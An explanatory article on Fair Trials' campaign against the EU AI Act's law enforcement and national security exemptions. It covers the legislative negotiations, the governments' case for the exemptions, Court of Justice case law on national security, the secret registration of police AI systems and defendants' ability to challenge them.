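# Fair Trials' criticism of the EU AI Act's exemptions for law enforcement and national security

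## The AI Act, Fair Trials, and two views of police exemptions

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers police forces, border guards and courts as well as companies, but it exempts law enforcement from some of its bans and duties and does not apply to systems used only for national security. Fair Trials, an international organisation that campaigns on the right to a fair trial, has argued since 2021 that these exemptions take protection away from the people with the most to lose, those whom the police suspect or accuse of crimes. EU governments, which asked for many of the exemptions, answer that investigators need these tools and often need to use them discreetly, and that national security is outside the EU's authority.

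According to Fair Trials' *About Us* page, the human rights lawyer Stephen Jakobi founded the group in 1992 as Fair Trials Abroad, in response to well-known injustices in several parts of the world. It is now a Belgian foundation that relies on grants and donations and works mainly on criminal justice in Europe. It says it played a leading part in the reform of Interpol and in the EU laws that give suspects procedural rights. Its papers on the AI Act are advocacy, and it wrote most of them while legislators could still change the text.

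The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and bans a short list of practices. According to a summary by Ireland's Department of Enterprise, these include social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, profiling individuals to predict crime, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement, which means using live footage to identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The summary leaves out the exceptions, which are the subject of the dispute.

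The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, which the Act permits on conditions. Annex III lists many of them, including tools for policing, migration control and the courts. The provider, who develops such a system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the data behind it and, before anyone uses the system, confirm that it meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. The deployer, such as a police force, must keep a human in charge, and public bodies must usually assess the risks to fundamental rights before using the system. Details of most of these systems go into an EU database. A third set of rules requires transparency towards the public, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places few obligations on most other AI systems.

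### How the EU made the law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then each agree on their own version. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, until they have a common text for both bodies to adopt. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for the governments, under a mandate from the member states' ambassadors.

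The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. Five trilogues followed, the last from 6 to 8 December 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a January 2024 note in which the presidency asked ambassadors to endorse the result. (The presidency's notes on the Act all have this title and can be distinguished by date.) An official who was in the room told Investigate Europe (2025) that negotiators turned to the bans late in the final trilogue, at six in the morning, when they were exhausted after a night of talks.

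Parliament adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024, according to a note by the Council of the EU, and the governments approved it unanimously on 21 May, as reported in Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Much of the dispute, however, concerns exemptions from duties that do not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those used in policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

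### Fair Trials' case in 2021

Fair Trials set out its position in its *EU Commission ‘AI Act’ Consultation* (2021), four months after the Commission's proposal. It mainly objected to the Commission's decision to classify tools that predict crime or profile suspects as high-risk, which allowed police to use them under certain conditions. Fair Trials wanted these tools banned, along with tools that forecast crime by area and those that score defendants for pre-trial detention, sentencing or probation.

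One of Fair Trials' grounds was equal treatment. It argued that police records show what the police did, including whom they stopped, where they patrolled and which offences they wrote down. A system that learns from such records will flag people who resemble those already in them. Officers then pay more attention to these people and record more about them, which makes the next predictions look better founded. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not help much, because a postcode, a school record or a welfare claim can stand in for it. As a sign of how skewed the data already is, Fair Trials pointed out that 40% of foreign prisoners in Council of Europe states were awaiting trial, compared with 25% of all prisoners. That gap may have causes other than prejudice (judges tend to see a defendant without local ties as more likely to abscond), but a system trained on the figures would learn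 it whatever the cause.

Fair Trials' second objection was based on the presumption of innocence. A risk score can only show that a person shares traits with a group whose members offended at a certain rate, not what that person will do. Fair Trials accepted that no algorithm convicts anyone, but it objected that police can question, watch or even arrest people based on a score, and a court can keep them in custody, before anyone has proved anything against them.

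Fair Trials' example was the Top400, which the city of Amsterdam started in 2015 with the police and social services. It aimed to list the 400 young people under 16 most at risk of committing crimes. A child could score for being arrested as a suspect, even without a charge or conviction, for links to a "gang", for missing school or changing schools often, or for being under police surveillance. No criminal court had tested this information. Fair Trials wrote that a third of those on the list were young Dutch Moroccan men.

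The Top400 example illustrates the presumption of innocence better than AI. Fair Trials called the Top400 a "risk-modelling profiling system" but did not explain what its software does, and a clerk could apply most of the criteria by hand. The final Act does not cover traditional software that only executes rules written by people, so a list of this sort might fall outside the Act even without an exemption.

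A defendant must be able to see and dispute the material the prosecution relies on, and Fair Trials doubted that this is possible with neural networks whose workings even experts cannot follow. The draft required systems to be understandable to their users, the police, but Fair Trials wanted the test to be whether the person affected, or their lawyer, could understand the output and build a defence on it. It also complained that the draft gave individuals no way to contest a decision or the system behind it.

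These grounds explain why Fair Trials opposed exemptions so strongly. The state has the most power over a person during arrest, detention and trial, and the draft relaxed its rules in those areas. Police did not have to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system. For reasons of public security, an authority could put a high-risk system into use without the normal conformity assessment. Developers could reuse personal data to test law enforcement tools if the tests led to no decisions about the people concerned. Fair Trials had little faith in that condition, because British police had stopped, searched and arrested people during supposed trials of facial recognition and other tools between 2016 and 2019.

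Fair Trials' claim that the draft gave Europol, the EU's police agency, "carte blanche" was weaker than some of its other criticisms. The clause it quoted exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that work with the EU under agreements on police cooperation. The accompanying recital names Europol as a party to such agreements, which does not amount to a general exemption for the agency.

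Fair Trials' first demand was prohibition, which is easy to miss in later summaries. If that failed, it wanted safeguards as a "bare minimum": independent testing for bias before and during use, written reasons showing how much weight a judge or officer gave to a system's output, notice to defendants that AI had played a part, and no protection for trade secrets in criminal cases. Even these safeguards came close to a ban, because Fair Trials said that a system should not be used unless tests could show it to be free of discrimination, and that such tests are not feasible in many member states, which do not collect the necessary data or forbid the recording of ethnicity. It also thought that nothing "less than certain" was accurate enough for criminal justice, a standard that eyewitnesses and most forensic methods would fail.

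Fair Trials conceded that the police exemption from informing people was probably there to protect tools that only work if suspects do not know about them. But it objected that the wording could cover almost any AI system in criminal justice, and argued that defendants must at some stage learn that such a system had affected their case.

### From one group to a coalition

In March 2022 Fair Trials and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinated a joint appeal, which the civil liberties monitor Statewatch published as *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*. Its 45 signatories included two professional bodies of European lawyers, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe and the European Criminal Bar Association. The appeal summarized the 2021 case, and its central demand was a ban on predictive and profiling systems.

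Parliament largely agreed. In June 2023 its members voted to ban remote biometric identification in public places and systems that assess the risk of a person or group offending. They also backed a public register of high-risk systems and a right to an explanation. In Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*, Griff Ferris, the organisation's senior legal and policy officer, called the vote "a historic result".

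By then the Council had adopted its own, very different position, and the campaign widened in response. In September 2023, during the trilogues, 115 organisations and individuals signed a statement that Amnesty International published as *EU policymakers*. EDRi coordinated this statement, according to Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*. Fair Trials signed it, but the two lawyers' bodies from 2022 are not on the list.

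The coalition demanded that the Act prohibit biometric surveillance, predictive policing and harmful uses of AI against migrants. It wanted police, migration and security agencies to register their high-risk systems in the public database like everyone else. It also wanted the Act to regulate these fields properly, with a full list of high-risk migration tools and no exclusion for national security.

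The coalition's demands went further than what Fair Trials had asked for alone. Fair Trials had hardly mentioned migration in its 2021 response, and had not mentioned the national security exclusion, which the Council only added the following year. Fair Trials had also accepted that some tools depend on secrecy, whereas the coalition rejected the registration exemptions outright and dismissed "sensitive operational data", the governments' term for what they wanted to keep confidential, as vague and broad.

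Fair Trials responded to the December 2023 deal in *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*. Ferris called the partial ban "a small victory" and said that the exemptions for police and national security showed how the Act "ultimately panders to police, government and industry". Fair Trials noted that the text was still unpublished and that a full analysis would have to wait.

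Fair Trials wrote that the Act partly banned "post" identification, which is used on recorded footage, but the negotiators had classed it as high-risk and required police to get authorisation to use it. Fair Trials also described police as exempt from transparency requirements "throughout the Act". This was too broad, because police still have to register most of their high-risk systems, though not publicly. It correctly said that the negotiators had kept the exclusion for national security and had not banned forecasts of crime by area.

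The remaining ban on crime prediction is narrow. It covers systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits, and it does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. Parliament's version also covered groups and did not include the word "solely". Adding that word probably accounts for most of the narrowing, since a police force can usually point to some other factor or to an officer who made the final decision.

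### The governments' case

The governments argue first that the EU lacks the authority to regulate national security. The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. On this view, the exclusion only keeps a single-market law out of a field that the member states never handed over. The Council's press release on the December deal, reproduced by Key4biz as *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), likewise says that the Act should not affect member states' competences in national security or any entity that carries out tasks in this area. In the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023, the Spanish presidency agreed that it was "imperative" to write the exception down, because doubts might persist about what national security covers. That is an odd reason, since the coalition also feared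 doubts about what the term means.

France pressed hardest for the exclusion of security and defence. Its representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", according to Investigate Europe, which worked from more than 100 internal documents. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. An unnamed source in Parliament said the fight over this clause was one of the toughest and that it was lost.

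A second argument concerns confidentiality. When the Council of the EU announced its position in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), it explained its changes for law enforcement by the need to respect the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. Similar reasoning is familiar from other police work. A trafficking ring that can look up which analytical tools a police force uses, and what they look for, can change its habits to avoid detection. Fair Trials had accepted the principle of confidentiality in 2021, so the disagreement here is over how much it should cover and how long it should last.

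Governments also argue that the tools are useful against serious crime. The presidency wrote in November 2023 that police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". It had called predictive policing an important tool in a Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023. Investigate Europe found nearly the same words attributed to the Spanish ambassador in minutes from that month, which supports the accuracy of the leak. France wanted police to remain able to use signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist threat. The October note also lists the crimes for which police might use live facial recognition, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and the sexual exploitation of children. Delay in these cases can lead to deaths, and a ban without exceptions would apply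 to them as well.

The passages on policing in the two notes include no figure for crimes solved or prevented. The presidency asserted that predictive policing in particular was useful, whereas Fair Trials had at least explained how it could do harm.

The governments' stronger reply is that police who are exempt from part of the AI Act remain subject to data protection law, national constitutions and the courts. The October note records that member states thought the Act did not need an explicit right to a judicial remedy because national law already provides one. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer critical of government algorithms, told Investigate Europe that the exemptions would matter little in practice, since an exception in one law does not make a practice lawful under all the others. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, saying that oversight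 mostly starts after the violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

The Council also made concessions. In a January 2024 note, its presidency told ambassadors that the deal preserved all the law enforcement exceptions in their revised mandate, including the waiver of conformity assessment in urgent cases without a judge's permission. The fundamental rights impact assessment, which Parliament had insisted on, survived in a "light version" that would be "relatively easy to comply with". In return, the governments accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, would supervise police systems, and that the Commission could review the waivers. They also accepted safeguards on live facial recognition and a requirement that police obtain authorisation for retrospective biometric identification, if necessary up to 48 hours afterwards.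 The presidency wanted ambassadors to approve the deal and so had reason to stress what it had won, which makes the note more reliable on the concessions than on the gains. For example, it lists the freedom to test high-risk systems in real conditions without prior authorisation as a gain, but then includes approval by the supervising authority among the safeguards on such tests.

Governments have kept making the case since the Act took effect. In January 2026 Ireland, speaking for a group of member states, warned that the Commission's upcoming guidelines on high-risk systems should not undermine existing police capabilities or make established systems useless through overly broad requirements (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that 23 member states backed a letter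 to that effect. The Commission opened consultation on draft guidelines on 19 May (McCann FitzGerald, *Keeping Pace with the AI Act*, 2026).

The two sides still disagree about whether the national security exclusion can apply to ordinary policing, whether anyone can effectively challenge a police system that is registered where the public cannot see it, and how narrow the exceptions are for facial recognition and other remote biometric identification.

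## Whether the national security exclusion reaches ordinary policing

Read literally, the national security exclusion does not cover ordinary police work. It depends on what an AI system is used for, so a system used to investigate a burglary stays under the AI Act no matter who carries out the investigation. But the authority using the system is the first to decide whether its purpose is national security, and Article 2(3) sets out no procedure for checking that decision.

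### The wording

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the provision, which first states that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The provision then excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the articles, explains how the exclusion should apply.

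The word "exclusively" matters most to companies that sell to both intelligence services and police. If a provider markets a system for both national security and law enforcement, that word keeps the system within the Act, and the provider must make it comply. An intelligence service can still use the same system for national security without following the Act's rules.

"With or without modification" means that a security service can use an unchanged police tool without being subject to the Act. The recital says that a police system used in this way "should not fall within the scope", and a government might read this as excluding the whole system, including its use by the police. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "in so far" in the article, which limit the exclusion to the security use.

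The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as public bodies, including police forces doing national security work. But when an intelligence service helps to solve a robbery, it is doing law enforcement, and the Act applies.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. This is narrower than the article, under which a tool designed for another purpose can also be exempt because of how an authority uses it.

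### From military uses to national security

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, added national security to the exclusion in a note of 29 November 2021, a year before ministers adopted their common position. It presented the addition as a clarification and cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, on which governments base their claim to sole responsibility for national security.

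Fair Trials' response to the proposal, made three months earlier, does not discuss national security. Fair Trials later signed the coalition's demand to drop the exclusion, but the detailed legal argument came from an ally, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and four other groups endorsed ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), but Fair Trials is not listed among the endorsers.

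ECNL argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security, because developers do not build separate systems for investigating drug gangs and bomb threats. It gave the example of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national security tool, but authorities allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement. ECNL also pointed out that the Act mostly requires systems to be accurate, robust and secure. These requirements leave governments free to set their own security policy, and intelligence services need tools that work as much as anyone else does.

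The final wording partly addresses this criticism because the exclusion now depends on how a system is used, so the same tool can be excluded for one use and covered by the Act for another. Providers still have to guess whether a system must comply, because they need to know before they sell it.

ECNL wanted governments to show that each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, but it did not oppose every exemption. Its proposed amendment was weaker and provided only that exemptions would not affect how EU law applies to activities subject to it. The two sides disagree about which activities those are.

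The coalition repeated the objection after the negotiations, in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The named contributors came from ECNL, EDRi, Amnesty International and other groups, but again not from Fair Trials. They warned that governments could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without assessing its effect on fundamental rights, meeting the Act's technical standards or checking for discrimination. This is correct about the AI Act if the purpose really is national security. The contributors overstated the problem when they called national security "a largely digital rights-free zone", because other laws still apply. They had a stronger case in complaining that there are no clear national procedures for verifying that a threat is real and serious enough.

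### The Court of Justice's test

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already rejected the governments' argument from Article 4(2) in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and several other organisations had challenged French and Belgian rules that required phone and internet companies to keep data on whom all their users contacted, when and from where, but not on what they said. Nine governments, including France's, argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was to safeguard national security. The Court held that member states decide what their essential security interests are, but that adopting a measure to protect national security does not by itself exempt them from EU law.

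This undermines the idea that the treaty obliged legislators to write a blanket exclusion into the AI Act. It gives weaker support to the coalition's claim that the exclusion breaches settled case law, because the Court was deciding how far an existing EU law extended, whereas here the EU's legislators chose to leave national security out of a new one.

The judgment is more useful for defining national security. The legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou quotes the Court's definition in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). It includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures, "such as terrorist activities". The Court distinguished such threats from "the general and permanent risk" of disturbances to public security, even serious ones, and from the risk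 of serious crime. In a later judgment, it required the threat to be genuine and either present or foreseeable before a state could order indiscriminate data retention, according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026).

By this standard, burglary, drug trafficking and ordinary street protests are matters of public security, and police who use AI on them must follow the Act. Terrorism is harder to classify because the Court gives it as an example of a threat to national security, but the AI Act also treats it as a crime that police investigate and lists it among the grounds for using live facial recognition. A counter-terrorism unit could plausibly describe the same search as national security work or as policing. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court's distinction partly depends on how immediate a threat is, which a provider cannot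 know when it puts a system on the market.

The judgment also treats private companies differently from the state. If a government orders a phone company to keep data, EU law covers the company's processing, whatever the purpose of the order. If the state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies, EU privacy law for communications does not apply, and the limits come mainly from national constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes national security work by public and private bodies alike. Vogiatzoglou writes that this arguably conflicts with the case law, and notes that governments tried to put almost the same clause into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, after they lost in court.

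The conflict is not clear-cut, because the Court of Justice based its distinction on the wording of the directive on privacy in electronic communications, which excludes "activities of the State". The Court contrasted this with the 1995 data protection directive, which excluded all processing concerning state security, regardless of who carried it out. The AI Act's wording is much closer to that of the 1995 directive. A court that followed this reasoning could uphold the exclusion for contractors and still insist on a strict reading of "national security". Prabu and Wisniak, who both work for ECNL, themselves treat it as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI.

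### What applies outside the Act

Even if the exclusion stands, Vogiatzoglou expects it to matter less in practice than its critics fear. One reason is that the national security exclusion in EU data protection law, in her view, covers only government bodies acting alone. If the personal data first came from an internet provider or a police force, that law applies, and with it the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

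This protection may be weaker than she suggests. The Court's ruling on this point concerns processing by companies, such as storing data and giving the authorities access to it. It does not necessarily follow that EU law also governs what an intelligence service later does with the data on its own computers.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a more secure fallback, because it has no general exclusion for national security and binds every EU member state. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a larger organisation that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's new convention on AI excludes national security in Article 3, but refers to states' existing human rights obligations. The European Convention therefore still applies to an intelligence service's use of AI. However, it offers a person a remedy after a violation, whereas the AI Act is meant to make authorities test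 and document a system before they use it.

Vogiatzoglou's other reason is commercial. Few agencies can build advanced AI without industry, and a company that also wants to sell to police must produce a version that complies with the Act. A second version only for intelligence agencies may not be profitable. Gotham, a data analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, offers some support for this argument. Its users include French intelligence, German state police forces and Europol, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026).

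Even if a product complies with the Act, an intelligence service using it for national security has none of the duties the Act places on deployers. The Act's bans do not bind the service either.

### An invented example

Suppose an intelligence service hires a company to build a tool that compares faces in recorded footage with a database of photographs. At first only the service uses it, to trace members of a group planning to attack the national parliament. The AI Act does not apply to the service or the company. Any checks must come from the country's oversight of its intelligence services, its courts and, ultimately, the European Court of Human Rights. If the photographs came from a private firm, a data protection authority might also have a role.

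The police then ask for help with a murder that has nothing to do with the group. The service runs the search and sends them a name. Although no police officer has operated the tool, the service has now used it for law enforcement, so the Act should apply. The market surveillance authority, which for police systems is usually a data protection authority, could then examine the tool. But the authority would first have to learn of the search, and the service has good reason to keep its methods secret.

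If the service had instead come across the name during its own work and passed it on, the Act would probably not apply, since the police would have received intelligence rather than used an AI system. The criminal court would then be the only realistic check, and only if the prosecution revealed where the name came from. This is the case that worries Fair Trials, because the defendant may never find out that there was a match to dispute.

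The Act applies most clearly when the police later get their own access to the tool and use it on burglaries. According to Recital 24, a security tool used for law enforcement, even temporarily, falls under the Act, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies. Here that duty falls on the police, who may know little about how the company trained the system. The market surveillance authority can check compliance, but most of the duties it would enforce don't start until December 2027. The intelligence service can meanwhile keep using the same tool outside the Act.

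Finally, the police might use the tool to identify people at a demonstration and call this national security. Under the Court of Justice's definition, that claim should fail if the police fear only disorder. A judge could ask the Court to rule on this, but somebody has to bring a case first, and the people in the footage may not know that anyone has searched for their faces.

### Foreign police and Europol

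Article 2(4) separately excludes international police and judicial cooperation. Fair Trials claimed in 2021 that this exclusion gave Europol "carte blanche", and was concerned because Europol holds a lot of sensitive personal data and had recently set up a laboratory to explore new policing technology.

The claim is wrong under both the Council of the EU's November 2021 draft and the final Act, because the exclusion covers foreign authorities and international organisations, and Europol is an EU agency. The draft stated that the Act applies to EU agencies that provide or use AI systems, and Recital 23 of the final Act repeats this.

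The final text also adds a condition missing from the clause Fair Trials quoted. The exclusion covers foreign authorities only if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, and the bodies that supervise police under the Act should assess whether they do. European authorities remain accountable for how they use the results.

Defendants are still vulnerable because a foreign police force could identify a suspect with a system that falls short of the Act's standards and send the name to Europol or a national force. The defendant's lawyer would then have to challenge a match made by an authority that the Act does not bind.

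### Use of the exclusion so far

Prabu and Wisniak surveyed government uses of AI in four countries in February 2026 and reported no instance of a government relying on Article 2(3) to keep a system outside the Act. France cited public security to justify using AI cameras on crowds at the 2024 Olympics. It is an obvious candidate to invoke the exclusion, because it analyses communications data with algorithms to look for terrorists and, under a 2024 law, for foreign interference. Hungary, which made it an offence to take part in Pride events and used facial recognition on protesters, had not invoked the exclusion either.

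Their two examples of governments that invoked national security arose outside the Act, and neither has much to do with security. In 2018, Spain refused to release the source code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and its Supreme Court ordered the release in 2025. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for denying its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm. These cases give some support to the fear that governments will stretch the term, though the Spanish one also shows that a national court can stop them.

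The absence of known cases is weak evidence that governments are not using the exclusion, because security programmes are often classified and an authority that considers its system outside the Act has no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, thought in spring 2026 that the EU was unlikely to extend the Act to national security because of political pressure to simplify its digital rules. Limits would then have to come from national law. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan asked its government to define narrowly when AI use counts as national security, to separate this from criminal investigation, and to list all public-sector AI systems, including those used for national security, in a public register.

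## Whether police AI can be registered in secret and still be challenged

A defendant can challenge a police AI system that is missing from the public register, but first has to find out that the police used it. The AI Act mostly leaves disclosure to data protection law and criminal procedure, and both allow the police to withhold information.

### The public and secure parts of the register

The European Commission's *Article 49* reproduces the registration rules as amended in July 2026. Before selling a high-risk system listed in Annex III or putting it into service, a provider must register itself and the system in the EU database. A public authority that wants to use the system must also register itself and record the use. Normally anyone can read these entries, and the Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be user-friendly.

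Article 49(4) makes an exception for AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which are registered in a secure section that only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities responsible for such systems can access. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* limits each authority to its own country's part of that section.

The secure entries are also shorter. Statewatch's *Annex II*, part of its 2025 report *Automating Authority*, lists the required details. The provider of a police system gives its own name, the product's name and purpose, whether the product is in use, and in which countries. The provider leaves out the data and logic behind the system, any certificate from an outside assessor, and the instructions for use. The police force enters little more than its own name and a link to the provider's entry. A supervisor can see that a system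 exists, but must request documents to learn how it works.

The exception refers to points 1, 6 and 7 of Annex III, which cover biometrics, law enforcement and migration, but not to point 8, which covers the courts. A defendant can therefore use the public section to look up a tool that helps a judge research the law, but not one that helps police or prosecutors assess the reliability of evidence.

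Critics have sometimes overstated the exemption. Fair Trials overlooked the duty to register and providers' duty to tell police how a system works when it claimed that police were exempt from transparency requirements "throughout" the Act.

The coalition's 2024 analysis, which AlgorithmWatch published and to which Fair Trials did not contribute, made a different mistake, about providers that decide their system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk field, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Article 49(2) requires providers to register such systems, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirms. For police and migration systems, Article 49(4) only moves the entry to the secure section. The analysis claimed that providers selling to police or migration authorities do not have to register their reasons, and predicted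 "free and deregulated procurement of surveillance systems". The coalition was right that the entry for a police system does not include the provider's reasons, but the provider must still document them and show them to the authorities on request. A provider can never decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it profiles individuals.

### The related exemptions

Police do not have to publish even a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessments, but they must normally send the results to the market surveillance authority. They may be exempt from this where the authority has allowed early use of a system for exceptional reasons such as public security, a justification that AlgorithmWatch warned governments often misuse. AlgorithmWatch also objected that Article 27 does not explicitly require an authority to decide whether the risks are acceptable, or to consult the people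 affected. The legal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is only a minimum standard, so national authorities may be able to demand more.

The duty in Article 50 to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system does not cover systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. Police also don't have to tell people when they use permitted systems for recognising emotions or sorting people by biometric features. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of non-binding guidelines on them in July, but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated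 on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

Under Article 46, using a system before its conformity assessment is complete normally requires permission from the market surveillance authority. In an emergency, the police can start without permission if they request it during or promptly after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. The Act does not explain what happens to evidence that officers have already found through those results. But skipping the assessment removes less protection than it might seem, because the providers of most police systems carry it out themselves.

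The two-person check in Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law lifts this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. A police force cannot waive the check on its own authority.

Article 78 protects confidential information, including trade secrets and sensitive police data. If a police force develops a high-risk system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. The supervisor can see them immediately or take a copy, but only through staff with security clearance. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the integrity of criminal proceedings as one reason for confidentiality.

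Providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale, but a less noticed exemption excludes sensitive operational data held by police, according to *Chapter IX*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the original rules. A company might therefore never learn that its tool keeps flagging the wrong people.

### The rights of the defence

In 2021 Fair Trials based its argument on adversarial procedure, the principle that accused people must be able to see and answer the case against them. It cited rulings of the European Court of Human Rights that defendants should generally have unrestricted access to their case file and a chance to comment on the evidence. The principle also applies to decisions on pre-trial detention. Fair Trials therefore demanded that defendants learn about any use of AI in their case, from before arrest until after trial, even if the system only assisted an officer.

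The argument is strong for detention. If a risk score helps persuade a judge to keep someone in custody, the defence cannot answer it without knowing it exists. The argument is weaker for a stop in the street. A prosecutor who relies only on drugs found in a suspect's pocket is not using the score as evidence, and police often start investigations with tips from informants whom the defence never identifies. The score still matters if the defence disputes whether the officer had lawful grounds for the stop.

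Fair Trials objected to the police exemption from what is now Article 50, but removing it would not help most defendants. People scored by software in the background are not interacting with it, so there would be no notice to give. Article 26(11) of the final Act is more relevant because it requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or help make decisions about them. For law enforcement, however, it refers to the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing, which lets member states delay or withhold information to protect investigations.

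Fair Trials also feared that the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets, would stop defendants from examining commercial software. It argued that commercial interests do not justify withholding material from the defence. The law largely supports this argument. The Act's confidentiality rules do not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law, and the EU's 2012 directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings does not list commercial interests among its grounds for refusing access. Information about police methods is harder to obtain, because the directive allows refusal where strictly necessary to protect an important public interest, provided that the trial remains fair.

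The EU's legislators accepted much of the argument. Recital 59 acknowledges that suspects may struggle to get meaningful information about how an AI system works and to challenge its results in court. But no article requires the police to tell the defence that they used an AI system.

### Reasons for secrecy

The governments worry that criminals would adapt to police tools they can look up, and this concern is more pressing because the public part of the database is supposed to have a keyword search. A smuggling network could compare the tools that different border forces use and choose its route accordingly. An entry for a specialised tool might reveal that a small force had begun a particular kind of investigation.

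These are good reasons to keep a system's inputs and settings secret, but they do not justify hiding the existence of every system. The Act defines sensitive operational data as police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Disclosing the name of a widely sold product would rarely do that, and police forces often buy such products through public tenders. The secure section also includes tools that help officials examine asylum applications. Applicants might tailor their answers if they knew what such a tool looks for, but they would learn little from its name.

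Governments also overstated how much people can rely on remedies in national law, which are of little use to anyone who doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

### A stop based on a risk score

Suppose that in 2028 a city's police buy new software that estimates how likely people are to deal drugs. It uses arrest records, known contacts, addresses and officers' reports, so the ban on predictions based solely on profiling doesn't cover it. An officer looks up Adam, who is 19, sees a high score, searches him and finds some pills. The officer's report mentions only that Adam looked nervous.

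Adam's lawyer checks the EU database and finds nothing, because the entry is in the secure section. The impact assessment is not public either. The police may explain on their website how they use personal data, but the notice need not mention Adam or his score.

The lawyer's best first step is to use police data protection law to request the data that the force holds on Adam. The request doesn't require any suspicion that the police used AI. The force can refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation, and national law may let it decline to confirm that it holds any data. Adam can then ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf. The authority must at least tell him that it has made the necessary checks, though perhaps not what it found.

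He could also complain to the market surveillance authority, which will often be the same body. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain. The coalition's analysis was therefore wrong that public interest groups cannot. The authority can read the secure entry, demand documents and order the police or the provider to correct a fault. But it cannot acquit Adam, and he has little to put in a complaint without some sign that the police used AI.

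If Adam learns of the score, he can ask the police for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to know what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. Police are not generally exempt, but EU or national law can restrict the right. The officer may also insist that the search was based on Adam's nervousness, not the score. It is not settled whether a brief stop affects someone significantly enough to qualify, although an arrest probably would.

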